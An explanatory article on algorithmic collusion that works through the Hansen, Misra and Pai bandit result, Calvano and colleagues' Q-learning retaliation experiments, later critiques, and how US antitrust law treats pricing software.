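# Mallesh Pai's Algorithmic Collusion Result and the Debate over Whether Pricing Algorithms Collude

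## Competitive prices, collusion and the algorithms that set prices

Economists use the term algorithmic collusion for high prices that emerge when competing sellers let computer programs set their prices, even though nobody told the programs to cooperate. Concern has grown as pricing software has spread. In 2015 algorithms helped price about a third of the roughly 1,600 best-selling products on Amazon's marketplace, and by 2021 more than 130 companies offered pricing software, according to figures cited by Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2026) in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*.

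Competition law developed to stop rival merchants from meeting in secret, agreeing to raise prices and splitting the gains. The state bans such meetings and expects competition to keep prices down. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* describes this as the basic template of US law for well over a century. This approach leaves a gap, because software might produce cartel prices even if no one agrees to fix them.

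In simulations, pricing algorithms can arrive at prices above the competitive level. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021) showed this in *Algorithmic Collusion* with programs that ignore each other completely. Emilio Calvano and colleagues had shown it a little earlier with programs that learn to punish price cuts. Economists disagree about whether either outcome occurs in real markets, and part of the disagreement is about what "collusion" means.

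### Two sellers, two benchmark prices

The market that Hansen and colleagues simulated is small enough to solve by hand. Two sellers offer similar but not identical products. Production costs nothing. In each period each seller sells

quantity = 0.48 − 0.9 × own price + 0.6 × rival's price.

If one seller raises its price by 0.10, it loses 0.09 units of sales. The rival gains 0.06 of those units, and the other 0.03 are lost to both sellers because some customers buy nothing instead.

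With no costs, profit is price times quantity. A seller that charges p against a rival at r earns p × (0.48 − 0.9p + 0.6r), and a little calculus gives the price that maximises this:

best reply = (0.48 + 0.6r) / 1.8.

The competitive price, also called the Nash price, is the price at which no seller can earn more by changing its own price alone. Each seller's price is then the best reply to the other's. Putting p in place of r gives 1.8p = 0.48 + 0.6p, so p = 0.40. Each seller sells 0.36 units and earns 0.144.

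The competitive price in this market is above cost because the products differ. In the simplest textbook model, the products are identical and the cheaper seller takes every customer, so undercutting pushes the price down to cost, which would be zero here. When products differ, a seller that charges slightly more than its rival keeps most of its customers, and competition stops pushing the price down at 0.40.

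The monopoly price maximises the sellers' joint profit, so it is the price a single owner of both products would charge. If both products are priced at p, each sells 0.48 − 0.3p units. The coefficient falls from 0.9 to 0.3 because a common owner does not mind customers moving from one of its products to the other. Profit per product, p × (0.48 − 0.3p), peaks at p = 0.80, where each seller sells 0.24 units and earns 0.192, a third more than under competition. Any price above the competitive price of 0.40 is supra-competitive, whatever caused it.

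Two independent sellers wouldn't both charge 0.80, because each could earn more by undercutting the other. The best reply to a rival at 0.80 is (0.48 + 0.48) / 1.8, or about 0.53.

| Price of seller A | Price of seller B | Profit of A | Profit of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.144 | 0.144 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.192 | 0.192 |
| 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.256 | 0.064 |

Seller A raises its profit by a third by undercutting, and B loses two thirds of its own. B is then unlikely to stay at 0.80. Its best reply to A's price of 0.53 is 0.44, A's best reply to that is about 0.41, and within a few more rounds both sellers are back at 0.40.

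The calculation changes when the sellers set prices repeatedly. Suppose B answers any price cut by dropping to 0.40 and staying there. Undercutting now earns A an extra 0.064 once, but reduces its profit from 0.192 to 0.144 in every later period, a loss of 0.048 each time. Two periods of punishment more than cancel the gain. If A values next period's profit at 4/7 or more of today's (about 57%), it does better to keep its price at 0.80. Patient sellers can therefore sustain the monopoly price without communicating, provided each expects the other to retaliate.

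### Two meanings of "collusion"

Joseph Harrington, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, defines collusion by this kind of retaliation. Bichler and colleagues quote his definition, under which firms collude when they use "strategies that embody a reward–punishment scheme", rewarding a firm that keeps to the high price and punishing one that departs from it. This is collusion in the strict sense, and it is tacit if the sellers reach it without communication or agreement.

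Much of the computer-science literature uses "collusion" more loosely, for any lasting price above the competitive level that learning programs produce without being designed to. Bichler and colleagues adopt this outcome-based use, following Ibrahim Abada and co-authors' argument that a high price harms consumers whatever rule inside the program produced it. Hansen and colleagues also use the word loosely in their title, *Algorithmic Collusion*, since their programs do not observe a rival's price and so cannot punish a price cut.

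A regulator needs to know why a price is high, even if a customer who pays 0.80 has no reason to care, because the remedy depends on the cause. Banning programs that can retaliate would break up a scheme of reward and punishment but do nothing about a high price that has another cause. Some researchers would also reserve the word "collusion" for conduct that a seller could have avoided. Jason Hartline, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, told Quanta Magazine that collusion is "a two-way thing", in which a single player must be able to avoid colluding. He was responding to a result by Natalie Collina and colleagues in which one seller picks prices at random from a fixed distribution, without reacting to anything, and still causes a learning rival to raise its prices.

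### What American law requires

US law on price-fixing depends on whether firms made an agreement, not on the price or the punishment. Courts find this requirement in Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, restated that parallel conduct by competitors is not enough. Plaintiffs who lack direct evidence of an agreement must also show "plus factors", such as a motive to conspire or behaviour against a firm's own interest. Under *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in August 2025, even firms that knowingly imitate their competitors do not break Section 1 unless they have agreed to do so.

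Tacit collusion is thus generally lawful, though it can cost consumers as much as a cartel. Sethi's 2026 law review article, *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, gives the usual justification. Parallel prices may just be sensible responses to the same market conditions, and a court could stop them only by regulating prices or restricting their publication, which would do more harm than good.

Both appeals concerned hotels that used pricing software from the same vendor, Cendyn, but the courts ruled differently. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a complaint against Las Vegas hotels, and the Supreme Court declined to review that decision in April 2026. In July the Third Circuit revived a complaint against casino-hotels in Atlantic City. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) notes that this was the first time a federal appeals court had let such a claim past a motion to dismiss.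 The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the plaintiffs made different allegations. The Las Vegas plaintiffs had dropped their claim that the hotels agreed among themselves, and they did not allege that the software pooled confidential data. The Atlantic City plaintiffs alleged both, and also that the hotels accepted the recommended rates 90% of the time, but they have not yet proved these allegations.

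Enforcement follows the same line. The Justice Department settled with RealPage, a supplier of rent-setting software, in November 2025. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes the terms as prohibiting the use of competitively sensitive information to set rents. Daniel Glad, who leads the department's criminal antitrust work, stressed in a May 2026 speech, *Old Crime, New Code*, that the settlement does not ban algorithmic pricing in general and that Section 1 still requires a meeting of minds, though he was also keen to warn companies against shared pricing tools.

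States have gone a little further. Since January 2026, *California Business and Professions Code § 16729* (2025) has prohibited using a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy, or coercing someone into adopting the algorithm's recommended price. New York passed a law on algorithmic rent-setting, but a federal court has blocked part of it, according to PYMNTS's *Court Ruling Adds Constitutional Wrinkle to Algorithmic Pricing Debate* (2026).

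Nearly all of this concerns a shared tool that draws on competitors' data. In an analysis for the California Legislature, the definition requires that two or more persons use the algorithm and that it use competitor data. It does not cover two sellers who each run their own program on their own sales figures. Sethi reports that most scholars presume the Sherman Act does not cover them either, but argues the opposite. Sethi proposes that a court run such a program in a simulated market. If the program reliably settled on reward and punishment, the court could treat its use as an unlawful tacit agreement. Programs that ignore their rivals would presumably pass this test, even at a price of 0.80. Mallesh Pai, one of the three economists behind *Algorithmic Collusion*, made a similar point to Quanta Magazine, saying that a regulator who cannot point to a threat or an agreement will find it very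 hard to object that prices are simply too high.

### Bandits and Q-learning

Sellers in a real market do not know the demand formula. They have to find a good price by trying different prices and looking at the results, which vary from day to day for reasons unrelated to price. In each period, every pricing program therefore has to choose between charging the price with the best record so far (exploitation) and trying a price it knows less about (exploration). A program that explores too little may stay at 0.30 for good because 0.50 had a bad first day, while one that explores too much keeps giving up profit to test prices it already has good reason to reject.

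Bandit algorithms are a standard way to manage this. They are named after slot machines, or one-armed bandits, because they address the problem of a gambler who wants to find the best machine in a row without losing too much on the others. For a seller, each possible price is a machine. The program records only the profit from the price it charged, not what other prices would have brought. It needs no data on competitors, which makes it easier to run across thousands of products. Bichler and colleagues trace the idea of pricing by bandit to a 1974 paper by the economist Michael Rothschild.

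The bandit that matters most here is UCB, short for upper confidence bound. In every period it computes an index for each price and charges the price with the highest one:

index = average profit + √(2 ln t / n).

The average covers the periods in which the seller charged that price. Here t is the number of the current period, ln is the natural logarithm, and n is the number of times the seller has charged that price so far. The square root is a bonus for prices the seller has tried less often. It shrinks as n grows and rises slowly with t while a price goes unused, so early bad luck alone does not rule out a price for good. A price the seller has never charged has an infinite index, so the program tries every price once before it starts to choose among them.

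Take a program that has run for 10,000 periods with two prices. It has charged one of them 9,000 times for an average profit of 0.19, and the other 1,000 times for an average of 0.14. The bonuses are about 0.045 and 0.136, so the indices are 0.235 and 0.276, and the program picks the price with the worse record. If that price goes on earning 0.14, it takes roughly a thousand more trials before the better price comes out ahead again. (Hansen and colleagues ran their main simulations with a tuned version, whose bonus also depends on how much the profits at each price vary.)

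UCB is guaranteed to find the most profitable price in the long run for a seller with no competitors and stable demand, and no other algorithm loses less profit in the process. But the proof assumes that each price has a fixed average profit. With a rival in the market, the profit from each price also depends on what the rival charges. The price of 0.53 earns 0.256 against a rival at 0.80, but only about 0.24 × 0.53, or 0.13, against a rival at 0.40. A bandit that does not record the rival's price treats the difference as chance. Economists call a demand model misspecified when it leaves out something important like this.

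A cruder kind of bandit, ε-greedy, charges a random price in a small share of periods, say 1%, and the price with the best average in the rest. UCB chooses at random only to break ties, so two copies with the same records will otherwise make the same choice.

Q-learning can take the rival into account. It stores an estimated long-run value, Q, for each action in each situation, and in the pricing studies the situation is usually the pair of prices that the two sellers charged in the previous period. After each period the program updates one entry of its table:

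new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit now + δ × best Q in the next situation).

Here α, between 0 and 1, sets how far a single result moves the estimate, and δ sets how much future profit counts. The last term accounts for future profit, so a price that earns a lot today but leads to a situation with poor prospects gets a low value. The algorithm usually explores as in ε-greedy, by occasionally setting a random price.

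A program that remembers past prices has far more to store and learn. Hansen and colleagues let their sellers choose among 91 prices, from 0.10 to 1.00 in steps of 0.01. A UCB program needs 91 averages and 91 counts. A Q-learning program that remembers both sellers' last prices needs a value for each of the 91 prices after each of the 8,281 possible pairs of last prices. That is more than 750,000 entries, and the program has to visit an entry many times before its value is reliable.

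In return, it can represent a threat. It may assign the highest value to 0.80 when both programs charged 0.80, and to 0.40 when the rival charged 0.53. A program with those two entries rewards a high price and punishes a cut, even if no programmer intended it. A UCB program cannot store such a rule. It doesn't track the rival's price, so it responds to a cut only slowly, as its own profits fall and its averages change. If two UCB programs settle at 0.80, the threat of retaliation cannot be the reason.

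## Hansen, Misra and Pai: high prices from algorithms that ignore their rivals

Mallesh Pai, an economist at Rice University, published the 2021 paper in *Marketing Science* with Karsten Hansen and Kanishka Misra of the University of California, San Diego. It won the RAPSIG Best Pricing Paper Award, according to Rice University's *People, papers and presentations for Feb. 20, 2023* (2023). Their companion survey, *Collusive Outcomes via Pricing Algorithms*, distinguishes the result from earlier work on algorithms that respond to a rival's price.

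### The simulations

Hansen and colleagues put two UCB programs into the market with a competitive price of 0.40 and a monopoly price of 0.80. In each period, each program picks one of the 91 prices at the same time as the other. A run lasts 2 million periods, and the last 1,000 count as the long-run outcome. The economists did 500 runs at each of seven noise levels.

The noise is a random amount added to each seller's profit in every period. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 10, it lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and at a ratio of 1/10, it lies between −10 and 10. Even at a ratio of 10, the noise can be larger than the 0.048 in profit that each seller gains when the sellers raise their prices together from 0.40 to 0.80.

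| Signal-to-noise ratio | Median price | Runs with the two prices within one cent | Share of attainable profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.47 | 3% | 95% |
| 1/5 | 0.45 | 4% | 96% |
| 1/2.5 | 0.48 | 7% | 96% |
| 1 | 0.64 | 25% | 89% |
| 2.5 | 0.70 | 54% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.74 | 64% | 81% |
| 10 | 0.75 | 69% | 81% |

Prices end up near the competitive level when there is a lot of noise, and the two sellers' prices are only weakly related. With little noise, prices approach the monopoly level and usually match to the cent.

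The last column compares a seller's profit with what it could have earned if it had known the demand formula and its rival's usual prices. If the rival charges 0.75, the seller's most profitable price is about 0.52, which would raise its profit from 0.19 to 0.24. In the quiet markets, the programs typically have not settled on this more profitable price even after 2 million periods.

Two variations suggest that prices were high because the sellers' prices matched. When both sellers used ε-greedy, with a random price in 1% of periods, the median price was 0.41 or 0.42 at every noise level. When one seller used UCB and the other copied its price, the median ranged from 0.65 in the noisiest market to 0.80 in the quietest, about the same as for a single owner of both products.

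The main result held under a different demand formula and a different bandit rule, the Gittins index. It was more sensitive to noise that changes over time. In additional runs, Hansen and colleagues found that shrinking noise raised the price at a starting ratio of 1/2.5 from 0.48 to 0.74, while growing noise kept prices between 0.44 and 0.53 at every ratio. They take this as evidence that the earliest experiments, run when the programs have little data, decide the outcome. That seems only partly right, because the runs with growing noise start with little noise and still end with low prices.

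### Why 0.80 looks like the best price

Suppose a seller raises its price from 0.70 to 0.80. It loses 0.09 units of sales if its rival's price stays the same, but only 0.03 if the rival happens to raise its price by the same amount in the same period. A seller that does not record its rival's price cannot tell these cases apart. If the two prices have always moved together, the seller will estimate that demand falls by 0.3 for each unit increase in its price, when the true effect of its own price is 0.9. Its estimated demand is then 0.48 − 0.3 × price, and the most profitable price on that line is 0.80.

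Sellers think customers are less sensitive to price than they are, which makes a high price look attractive. The paper's abstract confusingly uses the phrase "overestimate the own price sensitivity" for this, because the slope of demand is a negative number and the bias moves the sellers' estimate of it up, from −0.9 to −0.3.

Prices can also move together only partly. Let ρ stand for how far the rival's price has moved, on average, for each unit of movement in the seller's own price. A seller that fits a straight line to its own data finds a slope of 0.9 − 0.6ρ in size, and if both sellers do this and their prices settle, they settle at

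price = 0.48 / (1.2 − 0.6ρ).

This gives the competitive price of 0.40 when ρ = 0, 0.53 when ρ = 0.5, and 0.80 when ρ = 1. Sellers who ignore each other therefore still charge the competitive price as long as their price changes are unrelated.

In 2015, Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt had already studied sellers who fit such lines, in *Learning and Pricing with Models That Do Not Explicitly Incorporate Competition*. According to Hansen and colleagues' summary, the outcome depends on what the sellers already know. Sellers reach the competitive price if they know the true slope and estimate only the intercept, and the monopoly price if they know the intercept and estimate the slope. If they know neither, prices can end up above or below the competitive level, depending on where they start. However, those sellers never experiment on purpose, and a regulator cannot observe which parameter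 a firm already knows, whereas noise in demand is at least measurable.

### The proof with two prices

The line-fitting argument assumes the link between the two prices, and a UCB program does not fit a line. Hansen and colleagues therefore proved that UCB programs can create the link themselves in a market with two prices and no noise.

Suppose the two prices are 0.40 and 0.80. Each seller earns 0.192 if both charge 0.80 and 0.144 if both charge 0.40. If only one charges 0.40, it earns 0.24 and the other sells nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each seller earns more at 0.40 whatever its rival charges, but both earn more if they both charge 0.80 than if they both charge 0.40.

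Each program starts by trying both prices once, in random order. If the two orders match, each program records a profit of 0.192 for the high price and 0.144 for the low one. If they don't, each records 0 for the high price and 0.24 for the low one. Either way, the two programs have identical records after two periods. They therefore choose the same price in period 3 and earn the same profit, which keeps their records identical, so their prices match in every later period.

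From then on, neither program can observe what undercutting earns, and each always earns 0.144 at the low price and 0.192 at the high price. Programs that began with misleading records of 0 for the high price and 0.24 for the low price take longer to reach these averages, but the bonus for rarely tried prices keeps both prices in use, and each joint trial pulls the averages closer. After that, the programs choose the low price only when its bonus has grown enough to cover the gap of 0.048. The bonus grows so slowly that these trials become steadily rarer. If the programs start by trying the prices in the same order, they charge the low price in about 20% of the first 10,000 periods and 1% of the first million, and its share keeps falling towards zero.

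With enough noise, the programs get different results from the same price and begin to experiment at different times. Each sometimes earns a high profit by undercutting the other, or sells nothing when it alone charges the high price, so both learn to prefer the low price. Hansen and colleagues left open how much noise this takes.

### Which programs end up at high prices

The proof covers two identical programs that start in the same period and face no noise, so it might not apply more widely. Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026), in *The Illusion of Collusion*, examined how far it extends, using the same kind of two-price game. They proved that two copies of any deterministic bandit, meaning a program whose records fully determine its next price, end up rating the high price best. Two ε-greedy programs that choose a fixed share of their prices at random never do so in the long run.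 Their random trials fall in different periods, so both keep learning what undercutting earns. The same holds for other programs that never stop choosing at random, provided their behaviour settles down.

Many practical programs are random at first and become predictable later, and whether they reach high prices depends on the method. One simple method tries prices at random for a fixed time and then commits to the best. The chance that two such programs commit to the high price shrinks exponentially as the trial gets longer. Another method is a version of ε-greedy that gradually stops choosing random prices. It is likely to lead to high prices if profit under competition is less than about a quarter of profit at the high price. In the market with prices of 0.40 and 0.80, profit under competition is three quarters of profit at the high price (0.144 against 0.192), so these programs would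 probably compete.

Unfortunately for customers, sellers have good reason to avoid the programs that reliably lead to competitive prices. These programs never stop choosing prices at random, so they keep losing profit on experiments. That makes them a poor choice for a seller with no rivals, which is the situation they are designed for.

Two programs can settle on high prices even if they aren't identical. Douglas and colleagues ran 73,000 simulations in which two UCB programs gave different weight to exploration, and 41.3% ended with both favoring the high price. When one program had a head start of up to 99 periods, the figure was 37.7% of 71,000. Small changes in profits or settings often flipped the result, so it would be hard to predict for any particular market. These simulations had no noise in demand. In a more complex market with 100 prices, adding noise brought UCB prices down from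 the maximum.

UCB also looks unusual among common learning programs. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) simulates price competition with identical products. Two UCB programs stayed near the highest allowed price, while 20 of the 21 pairings without UCB ended at competitive prices.

### Sellers who fit a demand curve

Many firms use a simpler method than a bandit. They fit a demand curve to their past sales and charge the best price on that curve. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, studied sellers who fit a linear demand curve that leaves out rivals' prices. Each seller first charges random prices for a while, independently of the others. It then stops experimenting, and in every period it refits the curve and charges the best price on it.

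Independent random prices protect the market at first, because they make ρ zero, but the protection wears off. In one of Hansen, Misra and Pai's example markets, the competitive price is 0.67 and the monopoly price is 1.00. A seller loses one unit of sales for each unit it adds to its own price, and gains half a unit for each unit its rival adds. If both sellers explored around 0.50, each correctly works out that its best reply is 0.625, and both raise their prices in the same period. Sales fall by only half as much as they would have if the rival had kept its price fixed, so each seller's fitted line becomes flatter and the price it estimates to be best rises again. The sellers have stopped experimenting, so there are no new independent price changes to correct the line.

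The proof assumes that, during exploration, every seller's average price is above its best reply to the others' average, or every seller's is below it. If all start above, they cut prices together, but because of the flatter lines, prices stop falling before they reach the competitive level. With two sellers, at least a quarter of all possible pairs of starting averages satisfy this assumption.

When the sellers share the same starting average, vary their prices very little around it and continue for a long time, those who start between the competitive and monopoly prices stay where they are. Oddly, those who start below the competitive price rise all the way to the monopoly price. They have further to rise together, and rising together misleads them. In simulations that started at 0.66, just under the competitive price, about a quarter of runs stayed near that price and the rest ended close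 to the monopoly price. More random variation during exploration brings prices closer to the competitive level.

Baek and colleagues also tried this in a model of Boston's rental housing, with 801 representative homes, each owned by a separate firm, and 920 representative households. They adapted a demand model from earlier research on American rentals and chose costs so that actual rents were the competitive prices. A single owner of every home would have charged about a quarter more. The firms explored for 50 periods around averages that ranged from 20% below to 30% above actual rents, then spent 450 periods fitting curves. The median rent ended above the competitive level for most of these starting points, but stayed close to it when firms explored around the competitive rents. Most of the increase came within the first 50 periods of curve-fitting.

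So the mechanism doesn't depend on having two identical products or linear demand. But the exercise isn't evidence that Boston rents are too high, because it assumes they are competitive.

These sellers stop experimenting, which matters for the result. Light and Wang (2026), in *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing*, found that when sellers who cannot see rivals' prices keep experimenting, prices settle at the competitive level if the experiments are independent. Prices settle above that level if the experiments are positively correlated, perhaps because the sellers' software updates prices on a common schedule.

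### Would a seller go on ignoring its rivals?

Sellers can often look up their rivals' prices. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, compared "oblivious" sellers, who leave rivals' prices out of their demand model, with "informed" sellers, who include them. In their setup, demand is noisy, and every seller adds small random changes to its model's recommended price.

If two oblivious sellers phase out these random changes, ρ is undetermined, and the same market can end at different prices in different runs. Most runs end above the competitive price when both sellers phase out their experiments on the same schedule, but prices cluster around the competitive level when the schedules differ. The schedules matter because ρ compares the rival's price movements with the seller's own. A seller that experiments far more than its rival has a ρ close to zero, so it learns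 the true slope and responds well to the rival's price. The rival generally keeps using a wrong slope and loses profit.

Each seller therefore has a reason to experiment more than the other. Wu and Zeevi argue that this leads oblivious sellers to experiment at a constant rate forever. Prices then fall to the competitive level, and the sellers earn slightly less than the competitive profit because experiments cost money. An informed seller can experiment less and less and earn the full competitive profit, whether or not its rival is informed. In this comparison, the market is stable only when every seller is informed, and prices are then competitive. On this view, high prices among oblivious sellers are "failures to learn".

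This is the strongest challenge to the practical importance of the 2021 result, but the comparison assumes that oblivious sellers have already joined the race to experiment. It leaves out pairs of sellers whose experiments fade on the same schedule, and in Wu and Zeevi's own simulations those pairs often end up charging more than the competitive price. Wu and Zeevi consider matching schedules unlikely without explicit coordination, but two sellers who buy the same software could have them by default. Douglas and colleagues raise this concern about algorithms from a common supplier. The model also assumes that collecting rivals' prices costs nothing, which is generous for a shop with thousands of products.

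### Is it collusion?

Hansen and colleagues noticed that firms could jointly gain from being "willfully misspecified", meaning that they knowingly choose software that doesn't account for their rivals. They asked whether competition authorities should worry if every firm does this, but did not answer. If the firms agreed to do it, this would presumably be an ordinary conspiracy, but the case is harder if each firm chooses alone.

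Even that case is not collusion in the strict sense. Calvano and colleagues distinguish collusion from high prices caused by a "failure to optimize". The UCB sellers fit the second description well, since in quiet markets they give up about a fifth of the profit they could earn.

High prices can also arise without threats or mistakes. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies a market where customers buy from the cheaper seller. One seller uses a no-regret algorithm, which guarantees that over time it does about as well as the best single price chosen in hindsight. The other draws its price each period from a fixed distribution that favours very high prices but includes a range of lower ones. The first seller learns to set high prices because its rival's price is usually high too, and the rival profits by occasionally undercutting it.

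They proved that both sellers then earn a substantial share of the monopoly profit. If the learner uses a stricter kind of algorithm, called no-swap-regret, the other seller can choose a price distribution such that neither seller could gain by switching to any other algorithm. By contrast, either of two UCB sellers at 0.75 could gain by undercutting the other. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues therefore attribute the 2021 result to symmetry between the programs, and conclude that the definition of algorithmic collusion may need to cover high prices without threats.

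Jason Hartline, who holds that collusion requires two sides, told Quanta Magazine that regulators should ban every pricing algorithm except the no-swap-regret kind. A seller using one of these could not have earned more by replacing every use of one price with some other price. If all sellers used such algorithms, prices would be competitive. His rule would ban the UCB sellers' algorithms even though they threaten nobody, because a seller charging 0.75 would have earned about a quarter more by charging 0.52 each time.

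Aaron Roth, one of Collina's co-authors, told Quanta Magazine for an October 2025 article that a seller can also fail this test by being "kind of dumb", which has not historically been illegal. Pai thinks the work by Collina and Roth matters because regulators need a threat or an agreement to point to. He said in the same article that researchers "still don't understand nearly as much as we want" about how pricing algorithms behave.

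## Q-learning that punishes price cuts, and the sceptics' case against it

In Hansen, Misra and Pai's low-noise markets, either seller could have earned more by undercutting the other, but neither program learned to do so. A year earlier, in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had reported high prices in markets where undercutting was unprofitable. Their programs could observe each other's last price, and each retaliated when the other undercut it.

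### The experiment

Two Q-learning programs sell similar products that cost 1 to make. Demand follows the logit formula, a standard model in which each customer buys one of the products or nothing, with odds that depend on the prices. The competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. The programs choose among 15 evenly spaced prices from 1.43 to 1.97, and they remember only the two prices from the previous period. Each program therefore has 225 possible situations and a table of 3,375 values, one for each price in each situation.

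The programs choose prices at random at first, and the share of random prices then shrinks towards zero. A run ends when neither program has changed its preferred price in any situation for 100,000 periods, and nearly all runs reached this point. The economists tried 10,000 combinations of two settings (the weight given to each new result and the speed at which random pricing fades) and ran each one 1,000 times.

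They measured the outcome by the profit gain:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

The profit gain is 0% under competition and 100% under monopoly. The average gain was between 70% and 90% across the settings. In the combination that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, it was 85%, so each seller earned 0.32 per period instead of the competitive 0.22. The gain fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

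Programs with no memory cannot retaliate, and the threat of retaliation does little to deter programs that put little weight on future profit. If that threat is what keeps prices high, both kinds should compete, and the results roughly matched this prediction. Programs without memory made only modest profit gains. When programs valued next period's profit at 35% of today's instead of 95%, the profit gain fell from over 80% to 16%. Up to 12 of those 16 points could come from the price grid, which doesn't include the exact competitive price.

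### The forced price cut

Once a run had settled, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period. After that, both programs followed their own rules.

In the runs where both programs had settled at 1.78, the rival responded by cutting its own price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, whatever the size of the original cut. The program that had cut first also moved to about that price, raising its own after a deep cut and lowering it further after a shallow one. Both prices then climbed, in most cases returning to their old level after five to seven periods. The cut cost the program that made it 3–4% of its discounted profit, which counts later profits for less. Over 95% of the forced cuts were unprofitable.

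The shallow cuts are the best evidence that prices don't just drift back to a resting point after a disturbance. After a cut from 1.78 to 1.74, both prices dropped to about 1.55 before recovering. With simple drift, the cut would have faded away without that further drop.

Calvano and colleagues call this collusion because it fits Harrington's definition. They also found that in about half the runs, each program's rule was a best reply to the other's at the prices they actually charged. Across all the runs, the average program lost only 0.2% of its future profit by not playing a best reply, far less than UCB sellers lose in quiet markets. They argue that firms would soon drop software that grossly failed to optimise, so high prices from near-optimal software are the more serious concern for regulators.

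### Threats compared with matching experiments

Unlike UCB sellers, these Q-learning sellers see what their rival charged. This is realistic on some marketplaces, such as Amazon, which lets sellers look up the current and past prices of any product.

The high prices also have a different cause. UCB sellers never learn what undercutting earns as long as their experiments coincide. Q-learning sellers have tried undercutting many times and learned that it leads to a price war. They also learn to return to high prices afterwards, since random experiments would otherwise keep disrupting them.

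Noise seems to do less damage to the Q-learning result. When overall demand varied at random, the profit gain fell from 85% to 80%, and larger swings reduced it to 70%. But this noise was mild. At the monopoly price, even the larger swings change a seller's profit by at most 0.11, slightly less than the seller gains from monopoly pricing. In Hansen and colleagues' least noisy market, the noise could be twice that gain. The demand swings also affected both Q-learning sellers at once, whereas Hansen and colleagues added noise to each seller's profit. So it's unclear which mechanism would survive longer in the same noisy market.

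Threats and biased learning can each keep profits high in the same market. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2024), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated speculators in a financial market who used reinforcement learning, the family of methods that includes Q-learning. The speculators relied on threats when there was little noise and prices reflected little of their information. Under other conditions, such as when there was more noise, biased learning kept their profits high without threats.

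### How long the learning takes

The most detailed criticism is *Artificial Collusion* by den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022). *Management Science* published it online in June 2026, according to the Tinbergen Institute's *Study on autonomous algorithmic collusion as a threat to competition* (2026). The figures below come from the 2022 working paper.

Their main objection is speed. Calvano and colleagues' programs needed between 400,000 and several million periods to settle, and 850,000 on average with settings in the middle of the range. How long that takes depends on how often a seller changes its price:

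| One price per | 400,000 periods | 850,000 periods | 3 million periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 1,100 years | 2,300 years | 8,200 years |
| Hour | 46 years | 97 years | 340 years |
| Five minutes | 3.8 years | 8.1 years | 29 years |
| Minute | 9 months | 1.6 years | 5.7 years |

Den Boer and colleagues give daily price updates as an example of what a firm might do in practice. At that rate, collusion would take more than a thousand years to emerge. Faster updates help only if enough customers respond to each price, and a shop that sells ten units a day learns almost nothing from a price that lasts five minutes.

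Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that Q-learning is slow, but they chose it for its simplicity. They point out that profits start to rise long before the programs settle, and that a period can be much shorter in financial markets.

Den Boer and colleagues argue that the delay is inherent in the method. They studied a version with only two prices, competitive and monopoly. A threat is worth learning only if the rival usually follows its own rule, and early on the rival mostly picks prices at random. A strategy that answers one price cut with permanently low prices becomes stable only when the share of random prices falls below 52%. A more forgiving strategy, which can return to high prices, becomes stable only below 29%. After that, both programs still have to choose the high price by chance several times, at nearly the same time.

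Phasing out random pricing faster doesn't solve the problem, because it makes these two collusive arrangements rarer. In the two-price market, 46% of runs ended in one of them under the original schedule. The share fell to 16% when random pricing faded ten times faster, and to 1% when it faded a hundred times faster.

### Does the profit arrive too late to matter?

Calvano and colleagues' programs give each period's profit 95% of the weight of the previous period's. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that profits after period 165 therefore add less than 0.1% to a seller's total discounted profit. During the first 165 periods, the programs choose prices almost entirely at random. They still earn more than the competitive profit, but only because most of the 15 available prices are above the competitive price. If the price range were centred on the competitive price, random pricing would earn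 over a fifth less than competitive pricing.

This makes the "profit gain" a poor guide to whether a firm would want the software. But the figure of 165 periods assumes that a firm values profit 5% less for each period it has to wait, which makes little sense if a period is as short as a day. Den Boer and colleagues note that daily prices and an annual interest rate of 3.7% imply a discount factor of 0.9999. The horizon is then about 84,500 periods, or 230 years. At the same interest rate, a firm that changed prices every five minutes would care a great deal about what it earned after eight years of learning.

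A weakness of this reply is that Q-learning works less well when future profits count for almost as much as current ones. In the two-price market, the share of collusive arrangements fell to zero as the discount factor approached 1. In the original market with 15 prices, the profit gain declined but stayed high. A high discount factor makes late profits more valuable, but it can also prevent the programs from learning the threats.

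### Identical programs and better alternatives

In the main experiment, both firms use the same algorithm, settings and price range, and start at the same moment. The starting values in their tables also depend on the demand formula, which the programs are supposedly not given. The published *Artificial Collusion* (2026) concludes in its abstract that this much synchronisation "suggests the need for an explicit cartel agreement".

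That seems too strong for some of the settings. In the working paper, den Boer and colleagues themselves expect that firms could choose the learning and experimentation rates independently, within reason, without changing the outcome much. They are less sure about different starting times.

The choice of algorithm is a bigger problem, because it presents sellers with a prisoner's dilemma. Den Boer and colleagues matched Q-learning against Exp3, a standard bandit algorithm that picks prices at random but favours those that have done better. They used a discount factor of 0.9999 and measured profits on the same scale, from 0 for competition to 100% for monopoly, but over the whole discounted horizon. Two Q-learning sellers each scored 49%. If one of them switched to Exp3, its score rose to 62% and its rival's fell to 26%. If both switched, each scored 37%.

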